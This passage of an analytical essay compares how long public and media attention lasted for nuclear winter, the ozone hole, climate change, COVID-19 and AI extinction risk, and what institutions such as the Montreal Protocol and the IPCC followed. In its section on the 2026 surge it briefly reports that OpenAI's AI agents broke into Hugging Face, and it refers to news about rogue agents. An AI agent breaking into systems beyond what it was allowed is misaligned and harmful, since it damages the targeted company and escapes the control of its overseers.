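The commercial explanation does not fit other signatories well. Heaven's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* names the former president of Estonia, Kersti Kaljulaid, and the California congressman Ted Lieu among those who signed the extinction statement. Most professors had no AI product to sell, though academics can also gain funding and prestige from a danger in their own field. Hendrycks said that many people in the field had worried privately for some time and called the statement a "coming out". Even the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who accused the companies of bluffing, conceded that most signatories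 meant well.

The available studies don't support the claim that warnings of extinction pushed AI's present harms out of the news. If they had, coverage of those harms should have fallen, at least relative to coverage of other risks. Instead, fraud and abuse accounted for much of the increase in coverage of danger in the English-language articles, and short-term risks gained the most coverage in Sweden. Present harms might have gained even more coverage without the talk of extinction, and regulators may respond differently from newspapers.

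The companies' signatures made the story more surprising, whatever their motives. Roose (2023) wrote in the first sentence of his *New York Times* article, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that the leaders were warning about technology "they were building".

### The trigger of 2023 beside the earlier ones

| Case | Had anyone observed the harm? | Had the people who warned made the thing? | Could the public test it? |
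|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear winter | No | No | No |
| Ozone hole | Ozone loss, but little damage to health | No | No |
| Hansen's testimony | Warming, but not most of its effects | No | They felt the heat but could not test its cause |
| COVID-19 | Yes, illness and deaths | No | They could catch it, but only tests and hospital reports showed its scale |
| AI | Fraud, bias and cheating, but no catastrophe | Some had | They could test the product but not the catastrophe |

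The clearest difference between 2023 and the earlier surges is that some of the people warning about AI were building it. Sagan did not build bombs, and the British Antarctic Survey did not manufacture CFCs. Makers are more credible because they know their product and seem to be speaking against their own interest, but they are also suspect because they profit from it. Critics in 2023 could therefore attack the warning as advertising, whereas Sagan's critics had to attack his politics or his calculation.

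ChatGPT played a part similar to the 1988 drought's. Reporters and readers had experienced something striking, and experts then told them what it might mean. Neither experience proved the experts' forecasts. Having ChatGPT write an essay shows that a machine can write fluently, but not whether people could control a far more capable one. The drought was at least an example of the harm Hansen predicted, whereas most people who tried ChatGPT found it useful or amusing. Its mistakes could also reassure them that AI was nowhere near taking over.

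Many people had not tried ChatGPT, either. In a Fox News poll in April 2023, about half of American voters said they were not very or not at all familiar with programs like it. They knew about AI from the news, which is also how most people who worried about the ozone layer knew about that problem.

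## How long each surge lasted

Newspapers can stop covering a danger while their readers still worry about it, so the length of a surge can be measured by coverage or by concern. The first measure is the time coverage takes to fall halfway from its peak to its level before the surge. The second is the time the share of worried people takes to do the same. Both need a figure from before the surge, and the second also needs polls that repeated the same question in the same words.

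No single kind of record covers all five cases. Scouras, Ice and Proper counted publications on nuclear winter, and the sociologist Allan Mazur studied American news about the ozone layer and the climate. Internet search data track attention to COVID-19 day by day. Several pollsters have repeated the same question about AI for years. These records can distinguish a surge of months from one of years, but they are too different to rank the five cases exactly.

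### Nuclear winter had faded by 1987

Scouras and colleagues tried to find every study up to 2020 that modelled the full path from smoke to climate. They added a selection of policy papers, from short commentaries to transcripts of congressional hearings. The number of publications peaked soon after the TTAPS paper of December 1983. It then fell, slowly at first and then faster, to one or two a year in 1987. Publication essentially stopped from 1994 to 2006.

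Nuclear winter held the attention of scientists and officials for about three years, and probably the public's for less. Running a climate simulation takes months, and journal review takes months more, so some papers published in 1985 and 1986 must have come from work that began when the story was fresh. Official interest followed a similar course. Scientists testified before Congress in 1984 and in March 1985. Congress also ordered the Defense Department to review the science in 1985 and to redo its report in 1986.

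In the summer of 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, two climate scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, reappraised nuclear winter in *Foreign Affairs*, where Sagan had published his policy argument. They had earlier worked on a three-dimensional simulation that supported TTAPS on how the atmosphere would respond to smoke, so it was hard to dismiss them as defenders of the Pentagon. Newer simulations, in which winds spread the smoke and rain removed some of it, showed much less cooling. Thompson and Schneider compared it to the change from summer to autumn rather than from summer to winter, which gave rise to the phrase "nuclear fall". They concluded that the most apocalyptic outcomes were extremely improbable. They still expected severe harm, because even a modest drop in temperature during the growing season can ruin a harvest, and people in countries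 far from the war would go hungry.

Their article cannot have started the decline, since the number of publications was already falling when it appeared, but it may have sped up the last part. It did not settle the science, and most of the interest had gone before scientists agreed on an answer. In the eight years after TTAPS, more than 25 researchers in the United States, the Soviet Union, Germany and Australia carried out eleven comprehensive studies. Many found milder effects than TTAPS had, but most still found significant global effects. Models of the early 1990s gave an average cooling over land of 10 to 20 °C.

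Scouras and colleagues discuss four possible reasons why governments lost interest, and they give most weight to the end of the Cold War. A large nuclear war then seemed improbable, and grant money went to more pressing subjects. But the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, four years after publications had dropped to one or two a year, so the end of the Cold War can explain the empty years from 1994 onwards but not the earlier decline. An earlier thaw in relations might explain that decline, because it was already easing the fear that had given Sagan his audience. Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev first met in November 1985, and in December 1987 they signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles.

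The remaining reasons are that nobody agreed on a remedy, that the science stayed uncertain and that opponents considered the science political. Sagan wanted to cut the world's arsenals below a threshold of between 500 and 2,000 warheads. Critics thought such cuts impractical or dangerous, and some argued that the prospect of a nuclear winter strengthened deterrence. This resembles the stage when people learn what a solution would require, in Downs's account. But all of these problems already existed in 1984, when attention was high, so they could have ended the surge only if officials took a year or two to decide not to act on nuclear winter.

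Research on nuclear winter resumed in 2007 without most of the attention it had once drawn. Two papers simulated a nuclear war between India and Pakistan and found that it would reduce rain and snow by 10 percent and cool the planet by 1.25 °C, with the cooling lasting for years. Studies with Swiss and Swedish funding followed, and American weapons laboratories produced two more, one of which found no nuclear winter effect. Congress held no hearings on this research. Scouras and colleagues point out that political interest in nuclear winter stayed low even as North Korea's weapons, China's build-up and Russia's invasion of Ukraine increased the danger of nuclear war again. This suggests that the end of the Cold War was not the only reason interest had declined.

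### Environmental stories that rose and fell together

Heavy coverage of the global environment lasted longer, from 1987 to 1990, perhaps partly because it had several subjects. Mazur and Lee (1993) concluded in *Sounding the Global Alarm* that *The New York Times*, a few other national news organisations and their sources had put the global environment on the American agenda in the late 1980s, apparently without anyone planning it. A few specific problems, each with its own constituency, became important stories at about the same time. Each story increased attention to the others, so reporters emphasised what the problems had in common.

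Environmental problems competed for news space, as in Hilgartner and Bosk's model, but a story about one also gave editors a reason to run a story about another. CFCs destroy ozone and also trap heat, so an article about one danger could mention the other. Similarly, burning rainforest releases carbon dioxide and wipes out species.

Mazur (1998) reported in *Global Environmental Change in the News* that the American media covered climate change, ozone depletion, rainforest destruction and species extinction prominently from 1987 to 1990, and that media in other countries soon followed. Coverage fell after 1990 and recovered little between 1992 and 1996, although global warming and other problems were getting worse and the White House was, at least ostensibly, sympathetic to environmental causes for most of that time.

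Coverage of Hansen's testimony and the ozone hole rose together, so nobody can time the two surges separately. Coverage stayed heavy for about two and a half years after Hansen spoke in June 1988. The ozone paper had appeared two years before the heavy coverage began. A count of articles on either subject alone might fall halfway back to its earlier level much sooner than a count of all the environmental stories, since readers who had lost interest in ozone could still follow news about the rainforest.

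Competing news could have started the fall in coverage after 1990, but it could not have kept it going for six years. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States was at war the following January, and the American economy was in recession. Hilgartner and Bosk's model predicts that such events would displace the environment from the news. Yet the fighting ended in February 1991, and coverage of the environment had still not recovered in 1996. Downs's explanation, that people get discouraged or bored, fits the later years better. The loss of related stories may also have contributed, since stories that draw attention to each other lose that support when coverage falls. So may the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in June 1991, which cooled the globe for about two years, leaving climate reporters without the record heat that had helped Hansen.

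Coverage of the ozone hole declined before the ozone layer had recovered. But governments had by then agreed to phase out CFCs, so readers had some reason to believe the problem was being dealt with. They had much less reason to believe this about climate change.

Attention to climate change returned several times. Coverage rose steeply in 2006 and 2007, around Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* and a major report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. It rose again around the Copenhagen summit of December 2009, the school strikes of 2019 and the Glasgow summit of 2021, with quieter years in between. Unlike the drought of 1988, most of these events were planned. Campaigners and diplomats can schedule a strike or a summit, so an issue with enough of their support can regain attention without extreme weather.

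### COVID-19: a peak before most of the deaths

The January wave of searches for COVID-19 faded within three weeks. The much larger second wave peaked on 16 March 2020.

When searches peaked, about 7,000 people worldwide had died of COVID-19, according to official counts. That was roughly one in a thousand of the almost 7 million deaths countries had reported by May 2023, when the WHO ended the emergency. In the United States, searches for "coronavirus" never again came near their March 2020 level, not even in January 2021, when more Americans were dying of COVID-19 each day than at any other time.

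Gozzi, Tizzani and colleagues found the same pattern on Reddit and Wikipedia in the spring of 2020. Activity rose with news coverage, soon levelled off and then declined, while coverage and case numbers remained high.

Searches can fall without concern falling. Someone who has learned the symptoms and whether the local school is open does not need to look them up again. People also changed their search terms, so a count of searches for "coronavirus" would miss someone who typed "covid test" in 2021. Both effects make attention look shorter-lived than it was, and both are reasons to doubt that boredom alone caused the decline. New variants, such as Omicron at the end of 2021, brought waves of attention back because they changed what people had to do.

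### Concern about AI after the first surge

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will end the human race. After its first poll, in the spring of 2023, YouGov reworded the question so that respondents did not have to accept that AI could do this. It also removed an earlier question about a pause in AI research and a mention of fears of "profound risks", which could have made people more negative. The result hardly changed. In the revised poll, 18 percent were very concerned, 28 percent were somewhat concerned, and 10 percent thought it impossible. AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes of extinction.

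Later readings come from YouGov (2023), from MarketingProfs, a marketing publication that summarised YouGov's poll of late 2024, and from YouGov (2025):

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The polls had 1,989 respondents in November 2023, 1,110 in late 2024 and 1,112 in June 2025. YouGov gives a margin of error of about 4 points for June 2025. When two polls each have a margin of 4 points, the margin for the difference between them is

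√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points

The rise from 37 to 43 percent in 2025 only just exceeds that. The November 2023 poll was larger and should have a margin of about 3 points, so the margin for comparing it with late 2024 is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. The 7-point fall is therefore probably real. The 3-point change between April and November 2023 could easily be chance.

Concern about extinction therefore fell in the year after the Bletchley Park summit and had recovered by the middle of 2025. YouGov was not yet asking the question before ChatGPT, so its polls don't show whether concern fell halfway back to its earlier level. The drop from a peak of 46 percent to a low of 36 percent went that far only if the earlier level was at least 26 percent.

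Mainstream coverage of generative AI was at its highest in January 2024 in the counts by Reitis-Munstermann and her colleagues, so a lack of AI news does not explain the fall. Much of the coverage was about business and everyday uses, which may be why people could read more about AI and worry less about extinction. The news studies that single out danger or long-term risk stop in 2023, so they cannot show how fast coverage of extinction declined.

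The recovery in 2025 looks more like a gradual souring on AI in general than a response to a sudden event. The share of Americans who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 40 percent in March 2025, 41 percent in April and 47 percent in June. YouGov (2026) found 46 percent in the spring of 2026, so the rise had stopped but not reversed. In the same months of 2025, the shares who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology and a loss of human creativity each rose by about 5 points. This shows that concern can grow without a surge like that of 2023.

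#### A level total that hides two opposite trends

A broader question does have readings from before ChatGPT. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports how many Americans are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life:

| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
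| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

Concern among all adults rose from 38 to 52 percent, and in three years it never fell close to the halfway point of 45 percent. By this measure, the 2023 surge left people at a higher level of worry.

The total stayed level because opposite changes among Republicans and Democrats cancelled out. Concern among Republicans rose from 45 percent to 59, but by 2025 it had fallen below 52, the halfway point between the two. Concern among Democrats held steady for a year and then rose. The changes were largest at the ends of the political spectrum. Concern rose from 45 to 63 percent among liberal Democrats between 2023 and 2026 and dropped by 14 points among conservative Republicans.

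Answers to the extinction question split in a similar way. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. If liberals make up about a quarter of American adults, their change alone would add nearly 5 points to the national figure and bring it close to 50 percent, assuming moderates' views stayed about the same.

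Pew's question is about AI in daily life, so a respondent may have been thinking of jobs or schoolwork. The 2026 survey also cannot show how people reacted to that summer's events, because Pew carried it out in June.

### The surge of 2026

In the spring of 2026, many Americans thought AI might be catastrophic, but very few treated it as a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted from 29 May to 3 June. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely.

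People were more afraid of what AI might do to politics and the economy. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), fears about AI made the top ten in Chapman University's yearly fear survey for the first time. Harm to the political process ranked third and harm to the economy seventh. Chapman published the results in October but collected the answers in the spring, before the second surge.

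Two kinds of event set off that surge. In July, OpenAI's AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described the break-in in a report the next month. In September, current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone. *Poll* (2026), from the conservative outlet The Blaze, links these warnings to a post by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called for slower development. Altman and Musk agreed with him.

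Politicians followed quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning the development of superintelligence, and President Trump rejected the idea. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes a mid-September forum in Washington where Sanders, a left-wing independent, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, were headline speakers.

Pollsters usually take up a subject late, and at least six national surveys on AI came out between mid-September and October. Worry was apparently growing abroad too. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in the same weeks.

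The July break-in and the September warnings probably combined to draw attention, much as the drought and Hansen's testimony did in 1988. Without the break-in, the employees' warnings would have resembled those of 2023, which people had already heard. The break-in was new because it did real damage, though nowhere near a catastrophe, but it might have remained a story about computer security if the employees had not spoken. By October 2026 it was too early to say how long the attention would last.

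### Why the polls of 2026 form no trend

The very high numbers in the September polls are not directly comparable with YouGov's series, because the questions differ. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten" human survival. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, fifteen months earlier, 43 percent were concerned that AI would end the human race. The 30-point difference may not reflect a rise in concern, because it is easier to be concerned about a potential threat, which may never be carried out, than about the end of the human race.

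Between 13 and 15 September, pollsters for the news outlet Politico asked 2,064 adults how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. In an October poll, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked whether there was a high risk of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
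| YouGov, June 2025 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico, in The Blaze, September 2026 | Risk that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |
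| ABC, Post and Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | Whether there is a high risk of extinction | 33% high risk |

The figure from Politico's poll depends on which answers one counts. Counting only respondents who were almost certain gives 17 percent, adding those who saw a significant risk gives 37 percent, and adding those who saw a moderate risk gives 63 percent, the figure the headlines used. ABC's figure of 33 percent is close to the 37 percent, so the two polls may agree quite well even though their headline figures are 30 points apart.

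YouGov has also asked several similar questions that are easy to mix up. Early in 2026, 41 percent of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That question covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses as well as AI, so it doesn't belong in the AI series either.

Only polls that repeat the same question can show whether the surge changed people's minds, and their results are mixed. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March 2026, before the surge. The Associated Press, as Common Dreams reports, found that about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, but that is a different worry with different causes. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell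 from 31 to 27 percent in a year, though it was still higher than in 2023 and 2024. If the public had become much more frightened in the autumn, Quinnipiac's result would probably have changed more, though people may consider the distant prospect of extinction separately from AI's effects on their daily lives.

Respondents worried most about the kind of danger that had just been in the news. In the ABC poll, 73 percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, more than twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. But even after months of news about rogue agents, 52 percent told Quinnipiac they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

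The partisan split also appeared in September, when 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Opinion on nuclear winter had similarly followed people's views on disarmament. Americans agreed more about what to do. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that they wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development.

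### Which dangers come back

Downs remarked that old issues regain attention more easily, which fits the ozone layer, climate change and AI. The next surge of attention to AI came less than three years after the Bletchley Park summit. COVID-19 returned to the centre of attention with each major variant until the illness became milder for most people and governments dropped their restrictions.

Nuclear winter is the exception. Political interest in it did not return, even after new research in 2007 improved on the 1983 calculations and the war in Ukraine made people think about nuclear weapons again from 2022. The most likely reason is that a nuclear winter cannot happen in part, so unless there is a nuclear war, journalists have only new simulations to report, whereas climate change produces heat waves and a virus produces new variants. Ungar's account, in which dramatic events draw attention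 to environmental warnings, explains returns of attention at least as well as it explains first surges.

Differences in organisation, rather than in events, could also explain why some surges lasted longer than others. Mazur and Lee stressed that each environmental problem of the late 1980s had its own constituency. Climate change has campaign groups, a research profession and a yearly summit, all of which generate news in quiet years. Nuclear winter had a small group of researchers and one celebrity, Carl Sagan, who died in 1996. Climate change has had both events and organisations, so we cannot tell from its history which matters more.

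By 2026 AI resembled nuclear winter less than it had in 2023. The catastrophe was still hypothetical, but AI had begun to produce incidents that reporters could cover, and institutes and lobbyists were working on it full time. If either explanation is right, attention to AI will return after it next fades.

Downs's cycle describes concern about AI less well. In the spring of 2026, AI had reached something like his last stage, in which a problem gets only occasional bursts of interest. Just 6 percent of voters put it among their top issues. But about half of Americans were still more concerned than excited about AI, as many as at the height of the first surge.

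## Institutions that followed the ozone hole and Hansen's testimony

Institutions usually outlast the public's interest, as Downs remarked. By the end of 1992 governments had set up a treaty and expert panels for the ozone layer, and a treaty and an expert panel for the climate, all of which still operate in 2026. Countries have given up almost all uses of the chemicals that the ozone treaty restricts, but people have released more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels since 1992 than in all the years before.

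### Four questions for an institution

An institutional result is a treaty, law, agency, assessment body or fund that follows a surge of attention and deals with the same risk. Speeches, failed bills and the recommendations of a conference do not count. The definition requires only that the institution came later, so it leaves open whether the surge had anything to do with it. Four questions help to grade such a result:

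1. Does it bind anyone, so that a state or company that ignores it breaks the law?
2. Does it have money and staff?
3. Can its members tighten it later without negotiating a new treaty or law?
4. Does it still exist, and does it still do its work?

An institution can do well on all four questions while the danger grows, if its rules cover the wrong things. An assessment body always fails the first question, because its founders asked it to describe the state of knowledge and left rule-making to others.

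### A convention without cuts

Negotiations on the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer began in 1982 under the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Governments adopted the convention on 22 March 1985, eight weeks before *Nature* published the readings from Halley, so it cannot be a result of the ozone hole. It may be a late result of the worry about spray cans in the 1970s.

States that joined the treaty promised to monitor the ozone layer, share research and take "appropriate measures" against activities that might harm it. The treaty did not define "appropriate" or limit CFCs. In the negotiations, each side had proposed the policy that would cost it least. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a ban on CFCs in spray cans, which most of them had already introduced. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have let its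 factories increase output because they had capacity to spare.

They agreed only to keep negotiating towards a protocol, a further treaty under the convention, binding on the states that ratify it. Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026) notes that the concrete obligations came with that protocol. But because of the convention, diplomats already had a forum and a timetable when the news from Antarctica arrived.

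### How the Montreal Protocol works

Delegates adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It took effect on 1 January 1989, after at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled had ratified it.

The original Montreal Protocol covered five CFCs and three halons, which are bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. Richer countries had to freeze their consumption of CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 percent of that level from mid-1993 and 50 percent from mid-1998. They only had to freeze their consumption of halons. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a country cannot meet its limit by closing its own factories and buying the same amount abroad.

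The limits apply to a weighted total. Each chemical has an ozone-depletion potential (ODP), which is the damage a kilogram of it does compared with a kilogram of CFC-11:

weighted total = sum of (tonnes of each chemical × its ODP)

Suppose a country used 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12, with an ODP of 1, and 500 tonnes of CFC-113, with an ODP of 0.8. Its weighted total is 1,000 × 1 + 500 × 0.8 = 1,400 tonnes, so a 50 percent cut leaves it 700. It could halve its use of both, or it could keep all its CFC-113, which electronics firms used to clean circuit boards, and reduce CFC-12 to 300 tonnes. Industry could therefore start with whatever was easiest to replace.

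Members also had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members a year after the treaty took effect, and limits on exports followed. Each new member made it more expensive to stay outside, because outsiders lost a supplier and a customer. The trade rules also removed the incentive to move a CFC factory to a country that had not joined. A non-member could be exempt from these rules if it showed that it kept to the same limits as members.

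Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of ozone-depleting substances per person a year could delay each step by ten years. Americans were using more than a kilogram each at the time, so poorer countries could argue that they had done little to cause the problem.

The most unusual part of the Protocol is its procedure for changing the deadlines. Changes to most treaties bind only the states that ratify them. Ratification takes years, and a government can opt out by doing nothing. Under the Protocol, expert panels review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. The members then meet, and if they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can bring the deadlines forward. The 1987 text also required this majority to account for at least half of the members' consumption. A 1990 revision replaced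 that condition with separate majorities among developed and developing countries. Six months after formal notice, the new dates bind every member, including any that voted against them. The members have always reached consensus, but those who object know they could lose a vote. Only adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which states have to ratify.

### From half to zero

A 50 percent cut would still have let chlorine build up in the stratosphere for decades. The members tightened the schedule for CFCs twice before most of the original cuts fell due:

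| Meeting | Cuts in CFCs from the 1986 level, for richer countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 20% from 1993, 50% from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 20% from 1993, 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997, 100% from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% from 1994, 100% from 1996 |

New measurements prompted the first revision. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists convened by NASA and other agencies, published a re-examination of satellite and ground-station records. It found that ozone had also declined over the latitudes of the United States and Europe, by 1.7 to 3 percent between 1969 and 1986, and by more in winter. The loss was far smaller than over Halley, but it was above hundreds of millions of people. The panel also concluded that man-made chlorine was the main cause of the Antarctic hole.

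The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and had promised in the 1970s to stop if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. The panel published its findings on 15 March, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out its CFC production.

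DuPont also had commercial reasons. Limits on CFCs would create a market for substitutes, which a large chemical company was well placed to supply. In 1980, two years after the United States banned CFCs as spray-can propellants, American producers and users formed an alliance to fight further national rules and lobby for an international agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times. If everyone faced the same limits, foreign competitors could not undercut them. The panel's findings can explain why DuPont changed its position within three weeks, but these commercial motives cannot, because they already existed on 4 March.

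China and India had not joined by 1990, and both wanted help with the cost of substitutes. In London the members therefore created the Multilateral Fund. Richer countries pay into it to cover poorer countries' extra costs of switching, such as refitting a refrigerator factory. It started with $160 million for three years and a promise of another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. An Executive Committee manages the fund, and UN agencies and the World Bank carry out much of the work, according to *Expanding the Watch* by the World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency. For 2024 to 2026 the members agreed on a budget of $965 million.

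Some of the substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), caused a new problem. They contain no chlorine and have almost no effect on ozone, but many trap more than a thousand times as much heat as the same mass of carbon dioxide. In 2016, at a meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, the members added HFCs to the ozone treaty and agreed to binding cuts of 80 to 85 percent over the following three decades. The WMO counts 164 parties to this Kigali Amendment and expects it to avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of the century. Malta was the last of the 27 EU countries to ratify it, UNEP's *ozonews* reported on 15 February 2026.

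### Results in the air

The 2022 edition of the treaty's required scientific assessment confirmed that countries had phased out nearly 99 percent of the banned substances, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The atmosphere responds much more slowly because CFCs survive for decades. The level of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way from its peak around 2000 to its level before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

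The size of the hole also depends on the weather. In 2025 it was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The amount of missing ozone peaked at 36.7 million tons, 27 percent below the average for 1990 to 2010 (WMO, 2026). In 2026 the ring of winds that keeps Antarctic air cold was unusually strong, and the hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. Its average area at the height of the season was 25 million square kilometres (NOAA, 2026). Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger if the chemicals had still been at their 2000 level. It was also shallower than other large holes, according to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026). In the deepest one, in 1994, ozone fell to 73 DU. Because the weather can make the treaty look more effective than it is,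 as in 2025, or less effective, as in 2026, the slow fall in the chemicals themselves is better evidence that it works.

The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Scientists met in Geneva in July 2026 to finish the next edition. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the full report will follow its executive summary at the end of the year. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) already gives the 2070s as the estimated date of the ozone hole's recovery.

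One reason for a later date is an exemption. The treaty does not limit chemicals that factories use as feedstock, the raw material for other products. Its members assumed that only 0.5 percent of this material would escape and that its use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), among them Susan Solomon, who led the 1986 expedition to McMurdo, found both assumptions wrong. Down To Earth quotes their study as finding that feedstock use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 percent now escapes. Together, these figures put emissions at some 19 times what negotiators would have expected for 2000. The leaks could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, to about 2073. That date implies recovery around 2066 without the leaks, far later than the WMO's 2040 for most of the world, so the two estimates presumably measure recovery differently.

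Outright violations have happened too. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising, although production should have ended worldwide in 2010. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell again. This response succeeded only because stations were measuring the air. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing. The Multilateral Fund pays for new factory equipment, but ozone monitoring in poorer countries relies on a much smaller trust fund and voluntary government contributions.

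### Toronto and its target

The Canadian government's conference on the changing atmosphere, planned long before Hansen testified, opened in Toronto four days after his testimony, on 27 June 1988. About 300 scientists and officials warned that humanity was conducting an uncontrolled experiment whose consequences could be "second only to a global nuclear war", according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Coping with Change*. They called for carbon dioxide emissions to be cut by 20 percent by 2005 and eventually by about 50 percent.

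The target was not binding, because participants, including ministers, attended as individuals and did not commit their governments. The conference still gave campaigners and politicians a number to ask for, and several European governments adopted national targets over the next few years. It also recommended a framework convention on the climate, which governments adopted in 1992. By 2005, global fossil fuel emissions were roughly a third higher than in 1988.

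### Which decisions came before Hansen spoke

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) met for the first time in November 1988, less than five months after Hansen's testimony. It is tempting to see one as the result of the other, but the dates do not support this:

- **October 1985:** Scientists at a meeting in Villach, Austria, warned of unprecedented warming in the next century and urged governments to start considering policies.
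- **May and June 1987:** The governing bodies of the WMO and UNEP asked for an intergovernmental assessment of climate science.
- **June 1988:** The WMO's executive council approved the new panel at a session that ended before Hansen spoke.
- **23 June 1988:** Hansen testified.
- **9 to 11 November 1988:** The IPCC held its first session in Geneva.
- **6 December 1988:** The UN General Assembly endorsed it.

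Hansen's testimony may have raised governments' interest in the first session and helped the resolution in the General Assembly, but it cannot have led to the decision to create the panel. American officials had wanted an intergovernmental body partly because they distrusted small groups of independent scientists, like the one at Villach, who made recommendations that no government had approved.

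The IPCC reviews published studies and does no research itself. The hundreds of scientists who do this work are nominated by governments and other organisations, and the IPCC does not pay them. Its three working groups cover the physical science, the effects of warming and ways of limiting it.

### How governments approve a summary

Governments accept each main report, often thousands of pages long, as a whole. The summary for policymakers goes through a stricter procedure that the IPCC calls approval. Experts and governments first send written comments on drafts. Delegates from more than 100 countries then meet the scientists for about a week, and the chair puts the text on a screen one sentence at a time. If a delegation objects, the scientists explain the evidence or suggest another wording, and a small group works separately on the hardest passages. The chair moves on once nobody objects.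 The scientists can reject any wording that conflicts with the main report, so governments can weaken or delete a finding but cannot insert an unsupported one.

Hansen told the Senate in 1988 that people were already changing the climate. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC stated that an unequivocal detection of human influence was unlikely for another decade or more. IPCC delegates meeting in Madrid in November 1995 debated how to describe that influence. The draft called it "appreciable", but Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected. After considering many alternatives, the delegates accepted "discernible", which the chairman, Bert Bolin, had suggested. Their conclusion was much the same as Hansen's, but more hedged.

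The procedure makes the IPCC slow and cautious, but governments that have approved every sentence of a summary find it hard to dismiss later. The drawbacks are greater when a finding bears on who should pay. In Berlin in 2014, delegates removed figures showing emissions by country income group from the summary on limiting warming because they feared the effect on treaty negotiations. The figures stayed in the main report, but few politicians read it.

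### An American law about research

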